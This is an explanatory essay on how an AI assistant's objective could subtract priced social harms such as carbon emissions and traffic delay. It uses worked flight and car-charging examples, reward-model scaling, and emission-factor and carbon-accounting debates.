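# Pricing congestion, emissions and depletion in an AI assistant's objective

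## What a social penalty in an assistant's objective is

An AI assistant that books flights, chooses routes or orders goods for a user has to rank the options. A social penalty is an amount the assistant subtracts from an option's score because the option harms people other than the user. Each harm is usually tiny. One more car on a busy road delays the drivers around it by a moment, and one more tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by an amount too small to detect. But these harms add up when a provider (the company that trains or operates the assistant) makes such choices for millions of people, as it may. Most of the tools for deciding how large the penalty should be come from economics, which has about a century of practice at pricing harms that market prices leave out.

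### Externalities and their price

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision behind it. Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the idea to AI in *Aligned with Whom*. In their account, an AI system creates an externality when it affects others without their agreement and without anyone compensating them. Their examples include surveillance, manipulation and unfair discrimination. They also give an example of a positive externality, a research tool whose benefits to society far exceed what its developer earns.

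They also count losses that arrive through market prices, such as lower wages for workers whom AI displaces. These "pecuniary" externalities fit poorly into a penalty because they mainly move money from one group to another, whereas delay and carbon dioxide harm people without giving anyone a matching gain. If an assistant's bookings push up fares, for example, airlines gain roughly what other travellers lose.

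The measure of an externality that matters for a decision is its marginal damage, the harm done by one more unit. Suppose a road carries 1,000 cars and one more car slows each of them by 0.3 seconds. No single driver notices the delay, but the marginal damage of the extra trip is five minutes of other drivers' time.

A Pigouvian price, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to marginal damage. Suppose one more tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage and the charge is $100 a tonne. A factory that would gain $120 by emitting a tonne goes ahead, and one that would gain $80 holds back. Both choices leave people better off in total. If the charge were $50, the second factory would emit too, for a net loss of $20. If it were $150, the first factory would hold back as well, and a net gain of $20 would be lost.

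So under the correct charge the first factory still pollutes. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about AI systems, where the aim is generally not to cut externalities to zero, "just to properly take them into account". As exceptions, they suggest that many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to be worth any benefit. A price is right for harms that society would accept in some quantity for a good enough reason, such as traffic delay and most emissions, while a flat prohibition makes more sense for the others.

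### The objective and its three unknowns

With a penalty included, the assistant's objective for an option *a* is:

score(*a*) = *V*(*a*) − (*p*₁ × *q*₁(*a*) + *p*₂ × *q*₂(*a*) + …)

*V*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the user. Each *q* is the amount of one kind of harm, in its own unit (tonnes of carbon dioxide, minutes of other people's delay, litres of water), and each *p* is the price per unit of that harm. The sum in brackets is the penalty term. The assistant chooses the option with the highest score.

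The formula is simple, but filling it in is difficult. Someone has to put the user's benefit and other people's harm on a common scale, since subtracting a penalty in dollars from a *V* in satisfaction points is meaningless. Someone also has to estimate the quantity, which is how much this particular action adds to the harm, and choose the price.

The example throughout is a choice between two flights for the same trip. The user cares only about the fare, so the flight with the lower sum of fare and penalty scores higher.

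| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $400 | $415 |
| Emissions | 450 kg | 350 kg |
| Fare plus penalty at $51 a tonne | $422.95 | $432.85 |
| Fare plus penalty at $150 a tonne | $467.50 | $467.50 |
| Fare plus penalty at $185 a tonne | $483.25 | $479.75 |

The assistant picks ticket A at $51 a tonne and ticket B at $185. Its choice changes at the break-even price of $150 a tonne, which is the extra cost to the user ($15) divided by the harm avoided (0.1 tonnes). Both $51 and $185 are published estimates of the social cost of carbon (the present value of all the damage from emitting one more tonne), so the estimates differ enough to change which ticket the user gets.

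The choice also depends on how much the user values each flight and how much their emissions differ. If flight B also lands an hour later and the user values that hour at $20, the gap in value grows to $35 and the break-even price rises to $350 a tonne. If instead the true difference in emissions is 50 kg rather than 100 kg, the break-even price rises to $300. In either case, the assistant should book A even at $185 a tonne. If both emissions figures are 50 kg too high, the booking doesn't change because the difference between them is the same.

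The penalty also differs from a Pigouvian tax in that nobody pays it. A user whose assistant picks B pays the airline $415, not $479.75. No treasury collects the other $64.75, and the people whom the emissions harm receive nothing. The only money that changes hands because of the penalty is the extra $15 on the fare, which the user pays.

Fifteen dollars and 100 kg are small amounts, but suppose the assistant faces this same pair a million times. Always choosing A saves users $15 million and adds 100,000 tonnes. At $185 a tonne the added damage is $18.5 million, so the cheap-flight habit leaves the world $3.5 million worse off. At $51 the damage is $5.1 million and the same habit comes out $9.9 million ahead. (This takes the listed emissions at face value. A plane with an empty seat may well fly anyway, so one booking can add much less than its listed share.)

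### Aligned with the user, or with everyone

Which of those two totals the assistant should consider depends on whose goals it is supposed to serve. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals and take into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

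In their example, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. If Mark finds out and carries on, the failure is one of social alignment, because the system did what he wanted at other people's expense. If he is dismayed, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and it harmed something he cared about.

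The same distinction applies to the flights. If a user wants the cheapest ticket, an assistant that books A is directly aligned, but whether it is socially aligned depends on the damage from 100 kg of carbon dioxide. If a user cares about emissions and would gladly pay $15 to avoid them, booking A is a direct failure, even without considering externalities. A social penalty matters for the first user, who did not ask the assistant to consider emissions.

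That makes it contentious, as Korinek and Balwit acknowledge. Full social alignment would require society to have a complete ranking of all the options, and they cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual preferences, short of dictatorship, can be relied on to produce one. But people do agree on many comparisons, so they propose a more modest standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the comparisons on which there is general agreement.

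Break-even prices can identify those comparisons. Suppose everyone accepts that the right carbon price lies between $51 and $185. A flight that emits 350 kg and costs $403 has a break-even price of $30 against flight A, so everyone should prefer it to A. If it cost $440, the break-even price would be $400, and everyone should prefer A. Flight B's break-even price of $150 falls in the disputed range. An assistant could act on the agreed cases while people argue about the rest, but somebody would still have to decide what it does with flight B in the meantime.

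### Where the term could sit

A provider can put a penalty in at least three places, and the choice affects who can see its value and how reliably the assistant applies it.

One place for the penalty is the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, a training process scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The provider could subtract the penalty from that score, which would lower the score for a practice booking of flight A. The model might then favour lower-emission options even in situations the training never covered. But nobody could find the size of the penalty by inspecting the finished model, and updating it to reflect a new estimate of the damage would require another round of training.

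The penalty can also go in the cost function of a planner or ranking tool, the ordinary software that an assistant calls to search for flights or plan a route. The price is then a number in the code, so the arithmetic is exact and an engineer can change the number without changing the model. But the penalty applies only to choices that pass through the tool, and it is lost if the assistant re-sorts the tool's list by fare.

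The last is a written instruction, such as "when comparing flights, treat each tonne of carbon dioxide as a cost of $185". Anyone who can see the instruction can dispute it. But the model has to find the emissions figures, calculate the cost and give it the weight the author intended, and it may fail at any of these steps.

Instruction and training overlap in practice. Anthropic publishes a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution during training to generate example interactions and rankings of responses. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its role in both supervised learning, where a model learns from examples, and reinforcement learning. A price in such a document could therefore shape the model itself.

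### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Neither company states a price per unit of harm in its passages on side effects and harm to third parties. They give other kinds of guidance, which differ considerably between the two companies.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company's models should behave. Its section "No other objectives" limits a model to goals that follow from its instructions and from the document itself. The model may not act as an enforcer of morality. It may consider OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity when interpreting a rule, but it may not pursue that mission as a goal unless someone explicitly instructs it to. An assistant would therefore be following instructions if it applied a carbon price set by OpenAI, a developer or the user, but it would be breaking the rules if it made up its own.

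OpenAI gives its reasons in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would find itself "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Korinek and Balwit describe the danger more harshly, writing that an altruist who acts on a mistaken idea of what society wants becomes a dictator.

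In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI wants the assistant to favour approaches that are minimally disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users". But the side effects it lists as examples are things like purchases, sent emails, deleted files and leaked data, and none resembles congestion or emissions. One worked example is a business trip from San Francisco to London. Before booking, the assistant confirms the dates, the hotel area, a preference for non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, with no mention of emissions.

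OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* summarise updates from December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and candour about what a model can do. The notes mention no change to the guidance on side effects.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives third parties a larger role. Its section on avoiding harm compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. It then lists factors that should affect the weight of a potential harm, including how probable and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how much difference the model's own action makes. Several of these would also go into an estimate of marginal damage. Anthropic leaves the model to decide how to combine the factors.

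*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It also says that training a model on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself, which is a reason for caution about adding a carbon penalty to the reward. But it accepts that rules make sense where individual judgment may not be robust enough. Small, diffuse harms look like such a case, because a model can't work out from good character alone whether a tonne of carbon dioxide does $51 of damage or $185.

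Judging each case separately has another problem. Anthropic asks the model to avoid actions whose risks "clearly" outweigh their benefits. The 100 kg difference between flights A and B will rarely seem clear enough to override a user's wish to save $15, so a model that applies this test one booking at a time could pick A every time, without the total over a million bookings ever affecting its choice. A penalty counts the harm on every booking in proportion to its size, however small. Anthropic does reason about totals elsewhere, when it asks Claude to be careful about nudging people towards its own views because it talks to so many people at once. The same reasoning would apply to the flights Claude books.

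## Putting user benefit and social cost on one scale

Suppose the assistant ranks flights A and B by a learned score that reflects everything the user cares about. Flight A gets 2.3 points and flight B gets 2.0. At a carbon price of $185 a tonne, the penalty is $83.25 for A and $64.75 for B. Subtracting the dollars from the points gives −80.95 and −62.75, so B wins. But if an engineer records the same penalties in thousands of dollars, they shrink to 0.083 and 0.065, and A wins. The choice of unit changes the ranking even though the flights and the carbon price are the same. Someone therefore has to work out how many points a dollar is worth before subtracting.

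### Money, time, welfare or points

Economists usually compare benefits and costs in money, using willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something. This suits an assistant that shops, because fares and estimates of carbon damage are already in dollars, which leaves things like time and comfort to convert. The drawback is that willingness to pay depends on a person's wealth.

Time can be the common unit instead of money when the main harm is delay. Everyone has 24 hours in a day, so counting minutes gives a rich driver's delay no more weight than a poor driver's. But the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide is estimated in dollars, and converting it to minutes requires a dollar value of time anyway.

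A scale of welfare units would measure how much better or worse off each person is, which is closest to what a social penalty is for. But nobody can observe these units directly, so someone would have to assume how much an extra dollar adds to the well-being of people in different circumstances.

Points from a learned score are convenient because the assistant may already use them, but they have no fixed meaning outside the model that produces them. The practical approach is therefore to set the penalty in dollars and convert it to points if the assistant uses them.

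### From choices to dollars

An analyst can estimate what people would pay for something that has no price tag by asking them to choose between pairs of options that differ in price and at least one other attribute. R Documentation's *Stated Preferences for Train Traveling* describes a data set in which 235 Dutch people made 2,929 choices, each between two train trips that differed in price, travel time, comfort and number of changes.

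The analyst then fits a choice model, which predicts how likely people are to pick each option. A common one, the logit model, gives each option a utility. With invented coefficients for a price and a delay, this might be:

*U* = −0.06 × (price in dollars) − 0.02 × (delay in minutes)

The probability that someone picks option 1 over option 2 is then:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*U*₁ − *U*₂)))

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose option 1 costs $10 less than option 2 but arrives 20 minutes later. The saving adds 0.6 to its utility and the delay subtracts 0.4, leaving it 0.2 ahead, so the model predicts that 55% of people will choose it. If the saving were only $6.67, the two effects would cancel and people would split evenly. Avoiding the 20-minute delay is therefore worth $6.67. Dividing the delay coefficient (0.02 per minute) by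 the price coefficient (0.06 per dollar) gives the same rate directly, 33 cents a minute or $20 an hour. When the choices come from a language model, the same division gives the price that the language model already applies.

The division is unreliable when the data contain little information about how people respond to price. Carson (2019) shows that the standard error of the ratio, the usual measure of its precision, is undefined because the true price coefficient could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the price coefficient above could lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.10, the value of the 20-minute delay could be anywhere from $4 to $20. Analysts can avoid the division by writing the model so that willingness to pay is one of the coefficients.

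To price time, a provider can start with values that governments publish. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses them to decide which projects deserve grants. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a railway crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. At $21.80 per person-hour, each person delayed loses about 73 cents' worth of time. With 1.52 people per car, the total over a year is $403,155. At the same hourly rate, the five minutes of delay that one extra car caused in the earlier road example would cost $1.82 if every car held only its driver.

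The figures vary with the kind of time and with the agency. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, sets its own values beside the federal ones:

| Kind of travel time | Value per hour | Value of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| California, personal travel | $16.45 | $5.48 |
| Federal, local personal travel | $21.80 | $7.27 |
| Federal, intercity personal travel | $28.20 | $9.40 |
| Federal, waiting on a local trip | $43.60 | $14.53 |

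California's figure is in 2021 dollars and the federal ones are in 2024 dollars, but inflation explains less than half of the gap between the first two rows. These values also depend on income. USDOT's guidance, first published in 1997, set the value of an hour as a percentage of hourly income, and California's $16.45 is about half the state's average wage.

The choice of row can matter as much as the carbon price. If flight B lands an hour later than A, valuing that hour at the intercity rate of $28.20 instead of $20 raises the break-even carbon price from $350 to $432 a tonne. An assistant can improve on the national average when valuing the user's own time, by asking the user or learning from past bookings, but it usually has only an average for the drivers it delays.

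### Points from a reward model

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which learns to score responses by training on people's comparisons between pairs of them. The standard formula for predicting these comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, is the logit formula above with reward scores in place of utilities. Its predictions depend only on differences between scores, so, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change them.

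The size of a point is also arbitrary and, unlike a constant that cancels, it affects a penalty. People's choices are noisy, and comparisons reveal the strength of a preference only relative to that noise. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes this using weights on different rewards and a "temperature" that measures how erratic the choices are. Multiplying both by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

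Modellers set the scale by convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assumes that the scale of the noise equals 1 when it derives the Bradley–Terry model. Economists make the same assumption in the logit model, as in *Multinomial logit*, a set of course slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory. A point on the resulting scale therefore partly measures how consistently the raters chose.

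This can accidentally change a carbon price. In the opening example, suppose the whole 0.3-point gap between the flights comes from the $15 difference in fare, so a dollar is worth 0.02 points. A price of $185 a tonne becomes 3.7 points a tonne. The extra 100 kg lowers flight A's score by 0.37 points, which is more than its 0.3-point lead, so the assistant books B.

Now the provider trains a successor on comparisons from raters who have the same preferences but choose more consistently. Every score difference doubles, so A's lead grows to 0.6 points. If the provider keeps the old coefficient of 3.7 points a tonne, the assistant switches to A. The effective carbon price has fallen to $92.50 a tonne, although nobody decided to lower it.

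The provider can solve this by measuring how many points a dollar is worth to each new reward model. It can write pairs of bookings that differ only in fare, have the model score both, and divide the difference in points by the difference in dollars. It should try several fare differences, since a model may not give a $50 saving ten times as many points as a $5 one.

The measured rate may still be wrong. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), comparisons alone can't separate what raters value from what they noticed or chose out of habit. If the raters skimmed past the fares, the score will fall too little for each extra dollar, and a penalty converted at that rate will be too small relative to comfort or arrival time. The rate may also not apply to other kinds of purchases. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items connected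 by similar training comparisons. A rate measured on flights may be useless for groceries if no rater ever weighed one against the other.

How often people agree that one response is better doesn't show how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling error with fixing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley–Terry, which infers value from how often people prefer one response to another, assigns the two corrections about the same value. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that relies only on better-or-worse comparisons can always find the best model, because the comparisons don't show how much one improvement is worth relative to another.

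To put user benefit in money terms, one study asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better of two responses, across more than 25,000 pairs, and trained a reward model to match those amounts. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. On pairs held out of training, the model's squared error was 56% lower than that of a model trained on comparisons alone. This is encouraging, but the test measured error against stated amounts, which favours the model trained on them.

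Whitfill and Slocum's method still doesn't produce a dollar scale. The labellers never had to pay the amounts they gave, and the method divides each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) to make different labellers comparable. A $5 judgment then counts as 2.5 from someone whose standard deviation is $2 and as 0.25 from someone whose standard deviation is $20. To subtract a carbon price, a provider would have to keep the original dollar amounts, which would also keep the differences between labellers that the division was meant to remove.

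### Comparing one person's loss with another's

An old objection in economics is that adding up utility across people is meaningless, because nobody can compare one person's gain with another's loss. A person's choices, including choices between gambles, can show how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, compared with their other preferences. However, the unit and zero point of the resulting utility numbers are arbitrary. If we triple all of one person's numbers, the predicted behaviour stays the same, but that person's weight in the total triples.

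In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) show how the scale of one player's payoffs affects the price of anarchy in a two-player game. This ratio is the best total payoff the players could reach divided by the total they get when each acts selfishly, using the worst selfish outcome if there are several. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change what either player does, but it raises the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. If the payoffs are multiplied instead of added, the ratio stays at 9/4 because the factor of three appears in both products and cancels.

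The same problem can change whether a toll appears to help or harm. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (December 2025), Shilov, He and colleagues studied two travellers on a network of three links, one of which slows down as more people use it. One traveller cares more about time and the other more about distance and money. Each traveller's benefit, or saving, is the cost at which they would stay at home minus the cost of the trip. The table gives the price of anarchy with and without a toll of 4 on the congested link. Lower is better, and a value of 1 would mean that selfish routing does as well as the best possible plan.

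| How the savings are combined | No toll | Toll of 4 | The toll looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 1.055 | 1.086 | worse |
| Multiply them | 1.134 | 1.057 | better |
| Take the smallest | 1.143 | 1.143 | neutral |

Adding the travellers' savings assumes that a unit of saving means the same for both, while multiplying them needs no common unit. Taking the smallest saving considers only the worse-off traveller, which requires a way to tell who that is. Each row's ratio measures the shortfall from a different optimum, so the ratios can't show how many dollars or minutes the toll gains or loses.

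Their simulation of Zurich, with 14,178 trips by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers, shows a similar disagreement. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 Swiss francs a kilometre makes traffic substantially more efficient, measured by total savings. But for the worst-off group, no toll they tried does better than having none.

The usual reply to the objection is that anyone who makes a choice that helps one person and harms another is already weighing the benefit against the harm. If an assistant books flight A, which saves its user $15 but adds 100 kg of carbon dioxide, it treats the harm to everyone else as worth less than $15. An assistant with no emissions penalty in its objective makes the same comparison with a carbon price of zero.

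Multiplying people's savings instead of adding them still trades one person's gain against another's loss, but in percentages rather than dollars. Suppose two people have savings of $100 and $10, and a change takes $10 from the first and gives $2 to the second. The sum falls from $110 to $102, but the product rises from 1,000 to 1,080 because the second person's 20% gain outweighs the first person's 10% loss. The product also makes a poor penalty term, since the weight on each person's loss depends on how much that person is already saving, and a fixed price per minute or per tonne can't reflect that.

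So the reply rebuts the claim that an assistant should avoid comparing people at all, but it doesn't settle which comparison to use. Adding up dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which gives more influence to people who can pay more. Weighting losses by income is one way to correct for that.

### Goods that people refuse to price

Some people refuse to trade certain things for any amount of money. A parent may reject any saving that would put more traffic outside a school, and a user may refuse to break a religious dietary rule for a discount. In a choice experiment, such a person picks the same option at every price offered, so the estimated price coefficient is near zero. Dividing by that coefficient to estimate willingness to pay gives an enormous figure that reflects the refusal more than any amount the person would pay.

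The estimated cost also depends on whether people are asked what they would pay to avoid a harm or what they would accept to put up with it. A household might be able to pay only $50 to keep traffic off its street, yet turn down $5,000 to allow it. Using the $50 figure would treat the household's limited budget as a lack of concern.

For effects that are hard to price, USDOT (2024) sensibly tells grant applicants to give a money value if they can, physical units if they can't, and a written description if neither is possible. The danger is that an effect without a price counts as zero when someone adds up the rest. In May 2025, USDOT stopped recommending a money value for carbon dioxide, and Caltrans's comparison now lists the federal value as $0. An assistant's penalty term likewise counts any harm it omits as zero.

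Alternatively, the assistant can apply a constraint, discarding every option that breaks a limit, such as a route past the school at opening time, and then picking the highest-scoring option that remains. This works for harms that call for a flat prohibition, but it puts erratic prices on harms that people trade off. A limit of 400 kg per flight would rule out A and make the user buy B, at $150 per tonne avoided. If the only flight under the limit emitted 350 kg and cost $300 more than A, the user would pay $3,000 per tonne avoided. The limit would also put no price on emissions below 400 kg.

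Another method is to rank the options by the unpriced harm first and use the fare only to break ties. No one has to put a price on the harm, but even the smallest reduction in it then outweighs any saving. A $900 flight that emits 349 kg would beat flight B at $415, which means spending $485 to avoid one kilogram. Treating flights within 20 kg of each other as tied would prevent that, although someone would have to choose the 20 kg threshold.

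The assistant can also leave the quantities in their own units and ask the user to choose, for example by saying that B costs $15 more and emits 100 kg less. This respects a user who doesn't want to put a price on emissions. But the people who bear the harm aren't in the conversation, so their refusal to accept that harm can count only if someone has already included it in a limit or a price.

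## Measuring what one action adds

The earlier sums used 450 kg for flight A and 350 kg for flight B, which are each one passenger's share of a plane's emissions. A penalty should instead be based on total emissions if the assistant makes the booking minus total emissions if it doesn't. Gagnon and O'Shaughnessy (2024), in *Consequential Analysis of the Greenhouse Gas Emissions Impacts*, call estimating this difference consequential analysis. They contrast it with attributional analysis, which divides emissions among products, companies or countries. A share can help to settle who is responsible for what, but it can be a poor guide to what changes when someone acts, and electricity is the clearest example.

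### Average and marginal emission factors

An average emission factor is a grid's total emissions divided by its total consumption. A marginal emission factor is the change in emissions that one more unit of consumption causes. The two differ because some power plants emit more than others per unit of electricity. S&P Global (2023) puts coal plants at around 1 short ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, gas plants at about half that, and wind and solar farms at zero. In metric units, gas power emits about 0.45 kg per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

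Suppose a user wants 10 kWh in the car by tomorrow afternoon. At 8 p.m., nuclear plants and wind farms supply 80% of the grid's power and gas plants supply the rest. The nuclear plants already run at full output, and the wind farms can't produce more than the wind allows, so the grid operator turns up a gas plant to supply the car. That plant emits an extra 4.5 kg of CO2. The average factor of 0.09 kg per kWh gives only 0.9 kg for the charge.

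At noon the next day, the grid has more solar power than it can use, so the operator curtails some of it by ordering solar farms to cut their output. A few gas plants keep running because they are slow to restart, and they supply 40% of the power. The average factor therefore gives 1.8 kg for the charge, but the charge adds no emissions because the extra power comes from solar panels that would otherwise have been idle.

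| Time of charge | By the average factor | By the marginal factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 0.9 kg | 4.5 kg |
| Noon | 1.8 kg | 0 kg |

Using average factors puts the two times in the wrong order. If the user would pay 50 cents to have the car ready sooner, the true break-even carbon price for waiting is about $110 a tonne. An assistant using marginal factors and a carbon price of $185 would therefore wait until noon. With average factors, it would charge at 8 p.m. at any carbon price, because waiting appears to raise emissions as well as inconvenience the user.

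The GHG Protocol writes the standards that many companies use to report greenhouse gases. Its *Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts* (2025) points out that a new solar project in a region that already has a lot of solar power may mainly displace the output of existing solar projects, and so do little to reduce emissions.

According to *Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025), average factors suit an existing load that can't change, while marginal factors suit decisions that alter demand. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) also favors marginal factors for any decision that moves consumption between hours or regions, and applies this to the electricity that language models use.

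### Plants that respond and plants that get built

The 4.5 kg is a short-run figure. It assumes that the grid's plants and power lines stay as they are, and counts only the extra emissions from the plant that raises its output. A long-run marginal factor also counts the effects of what companies build or close because demand has changed. If millions of cars reliably charge at noon, solar farms earn more then, so developers have a reason to build more.

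Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, compared these factors using a model that projects which power plants the United States will build and how it will run them. They added 31 patterns of extra demand to the model, one at a time, starting in 2024. Some patterns fell mostly in daylight and others mostly at night. For each pattern, they calculated 20 years of emissions with and without the extra demand and checked how well each factor predicted the difference. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) in kilograms per megawatt-hour.

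| Factor | Calculated from 2024 alone | Calculated over the 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run marginal | 476 | 376 |
| Average | 201 | 174 |
| Long-run marginal | – | 131 |

On a 10 kWh charge, an error of 476 kg per megawatt-hour comes to 4.8 kg, more than the gas plant emitted in the example. The long-run error comes to 1.3 kg.

The short-run factor overestimated emissions for all 31 patterns because it was based on coal and gas plants supplying most of the extra power, whereas in the model the extra demand often led to new wind and solar farms. The average factor was more accurate because two errors happened to roughly cancel. It wrongly included existing hydroelectric and nuclear plants among the sources serving the new demand, and it underestimated the new wind and solar power. Gagnon and Cole warn that these errors might not cancel in another country or decade.

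The pattern over the day matters more than the overall error for an assistant that picks charging times, because only differences between the options affect its choice. In the model, demand in daylight generally caused fewer emissions than demand at night. Only the long-run factor predicted this well. The 2024 average factor showed a slight difference in the wrong direction, and the short-run factor showed almost no difference between day and night.

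The test favours the long-run factor in two ways. The same model produced both the factor and the outcomes, so the result can't show whether the American grid will develop as projected. And every pattern of demand lasted 20 years, the kind of change long-run factors are meant for. Even so, the long-run factor overestimated the emissions from mostly daytime demand and underestimated those from mostly night-time demand.

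*Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* (2025) examined car charging on the grid of the western United States and reached the compatible conclusion that rescheduling charging to minimise short-run marginal emissions may not bring the expected reductions in the long term. The study calculated the short-run rate in two ways because researchers have not agreed on a method.

The GHG Protocol's 2025 document recommends operating margin rates, which are short-run, for small and temporary changes. For large and permanent ones, it points to build margin rates, which cover the plants that companies build or retire in response. An assistant that moves one user's charge on one evening would therefore use the operating margin rate, because the change is temporary and too small to affect investment. A rule that sends a million cars to the noon hours every day is a large and permanent change, so the build margin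 rate fits better. If each car draws its 10 kWh over four hours, together they add 2.5 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

A provider that writes a factor into its planning software chooses a rule, even though the assistant applies it to one car at a time. The provider should therefore use long-run factors by default and short-run factors only for exceptions, such as a user who changes plans for one night.

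At that scale, the short-run factor for a single car is misleading even in the short run. Suppose the grid is curtailing 500 megawatts of solar power at noon. That is enough to charge 200,000 of the million cars, and gas plants have to supply the other 800,000. Average emissions are 3.6 kg per car, although every assistant would have counted its own car as zero. The provider needs to measure the effect of the whole shift and divide it by the number of cars.

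Some people doubt that anyone should schedule demand by marginal factors. Electricity Maps' *Marginal signals in practice* argues that, because several electricity markets are linked and plants don't always follow the market's orders, the marginal plant is a useful economic concept but not a physical reality. Electricity Maps sells grid data, so it has a stake in which factors people use. Gagnon and O'Shaughnessy, who have no such product, also report that an incomplete consequential analysis can lead to worse decisions than a rule of thumb.

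The data have become easier to get. WattTime's *How to use the GHG Protocol's consequential electricity emissions reporting option* announces free worldwide estimates of both operating and build margins from the non-profit and its partners. It is hard to know how far to trust an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, especially where a legal cap on emissions may cancel a saving altogether.

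### The accounting rules for purchased electricity

A provider might try to take its quantities from companies' published emissions reports instead. Under the GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance, a company reports two totals for the emissions from the electricity it buys, known as Scope 2 emissions. The location-based total uses the grid's average emission factor. The market-based total reflects the company's contracts, for example to buy wind power.

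Neither total measures what one more kilowatt-hour adds. A charging network with enough wind contracts could report zero market-based emissions for the 8 p.m. charge, even though a gas plant burned fuel to supply it.

In October 2025 the Protocol proposed stricter rules for the market-based total. Large companies would have to match their clean-power contracts to their consumption hour by hour instead of over a year, and the clean power would have to be plausibly deliverable to where they use it. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) counts nearly 1,100 responses and describes support for both changes as low. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that 22% of respondents overall, but only 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. In July 2026 the Protocol's independent board called for more work on several market-based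 methods, so the 2015 guidance still applies.

A parallel consultation covered a proposed formula that multiplies the clean electricity a company procures in each hour by the grid's marginal rate in that hour. Of the 133 people and organisations that answered the question about the formula, 63% considered it inappropriate, according to GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026).

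Many opponents objected to the burden of collecting hourly data, not to marginal rates as such. Others complained that the formula credits a company with the emissions its projects avoid but ignores the emissions its own consumption causes. An assistant that charges for emissions needs to measure the ones its consumption causes.

The rules will stay unsettled for some time. A paper from the British accounting regulator (FRC, 2025) gave 2027 as the expected date for a final text. By the following summer the Protocol had merged the work into a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that a draft is now planned for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. Under the structure now being considered, companies would report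 physical emissions, contracts and the consequences of their actions in separate statements, and only the statement of consequences would resemble the quantity in a penalty term.

### A seat on a plane that departs anyway

Emissions figures for flights on booking sites are averages too. *Contrails are back in Google Flights* explains that Google Flights, Expedia and Booking.com all take theirs from the Travel Impact Model, which Google first published in 2022. According to its documentation, *Travel Impact Model*, the model estimates the distance flown, identifies the aircraft type and calculates the fuel burn with a method from the European Environment Agency. The Business Travel Magazine's *Travalyst scales up flight impact model* (2026) adds that the model also accounts for cabin class, seating layout and how full the plane is likely to be. Google offers the estimates to other software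 free of charge, so an assistant can look them up automatically.

The model then divides the plane's emissions between the passengers and any cargo. ICCT, the research organisation that runs the model's secretariat, gives the weights as 100 kg for each passenger, including baggage, and 50 kg for each seat. Suppose flight A emits 86.4 tonnes and carries 160 passengers, 180 seats and 5 tonnes of cargo. Passengers and seats weigh 25 tonnes by this formula, five-sixths of the load, so the model assigns 72 tonnes of the emissions to passengers. If all the seats are in one cabin class, each passenger's share is 450 kg.

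But flight A will take off whether or not this user is on it. One more passenger adds only the fuel needed to carry a person and some bags, which is a small amount and about the same on flight B. On this reasoning, the 100 kg difference almost disappears, and the assistant should book the cheaper ticket at any plausible carbon price.

The flaw is that airlines add and cut flights according to how many people book. Suppose the airline adds one more flight like A for every 160 extra bookings. Most bookings then change nothing, but about one in 160 leads to another flight and adds the passengers' 72 tonnes. Since nobody can tell in advance which booking that will be, the expected effect of each is 72 tonnes divided by 160, or 450 kg, which is the average again. The expected effect would be the same if the airline added ten flights for every 1,600 extra bookings, because each booking would have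 a tenth of the chance of causing ten times the effect.

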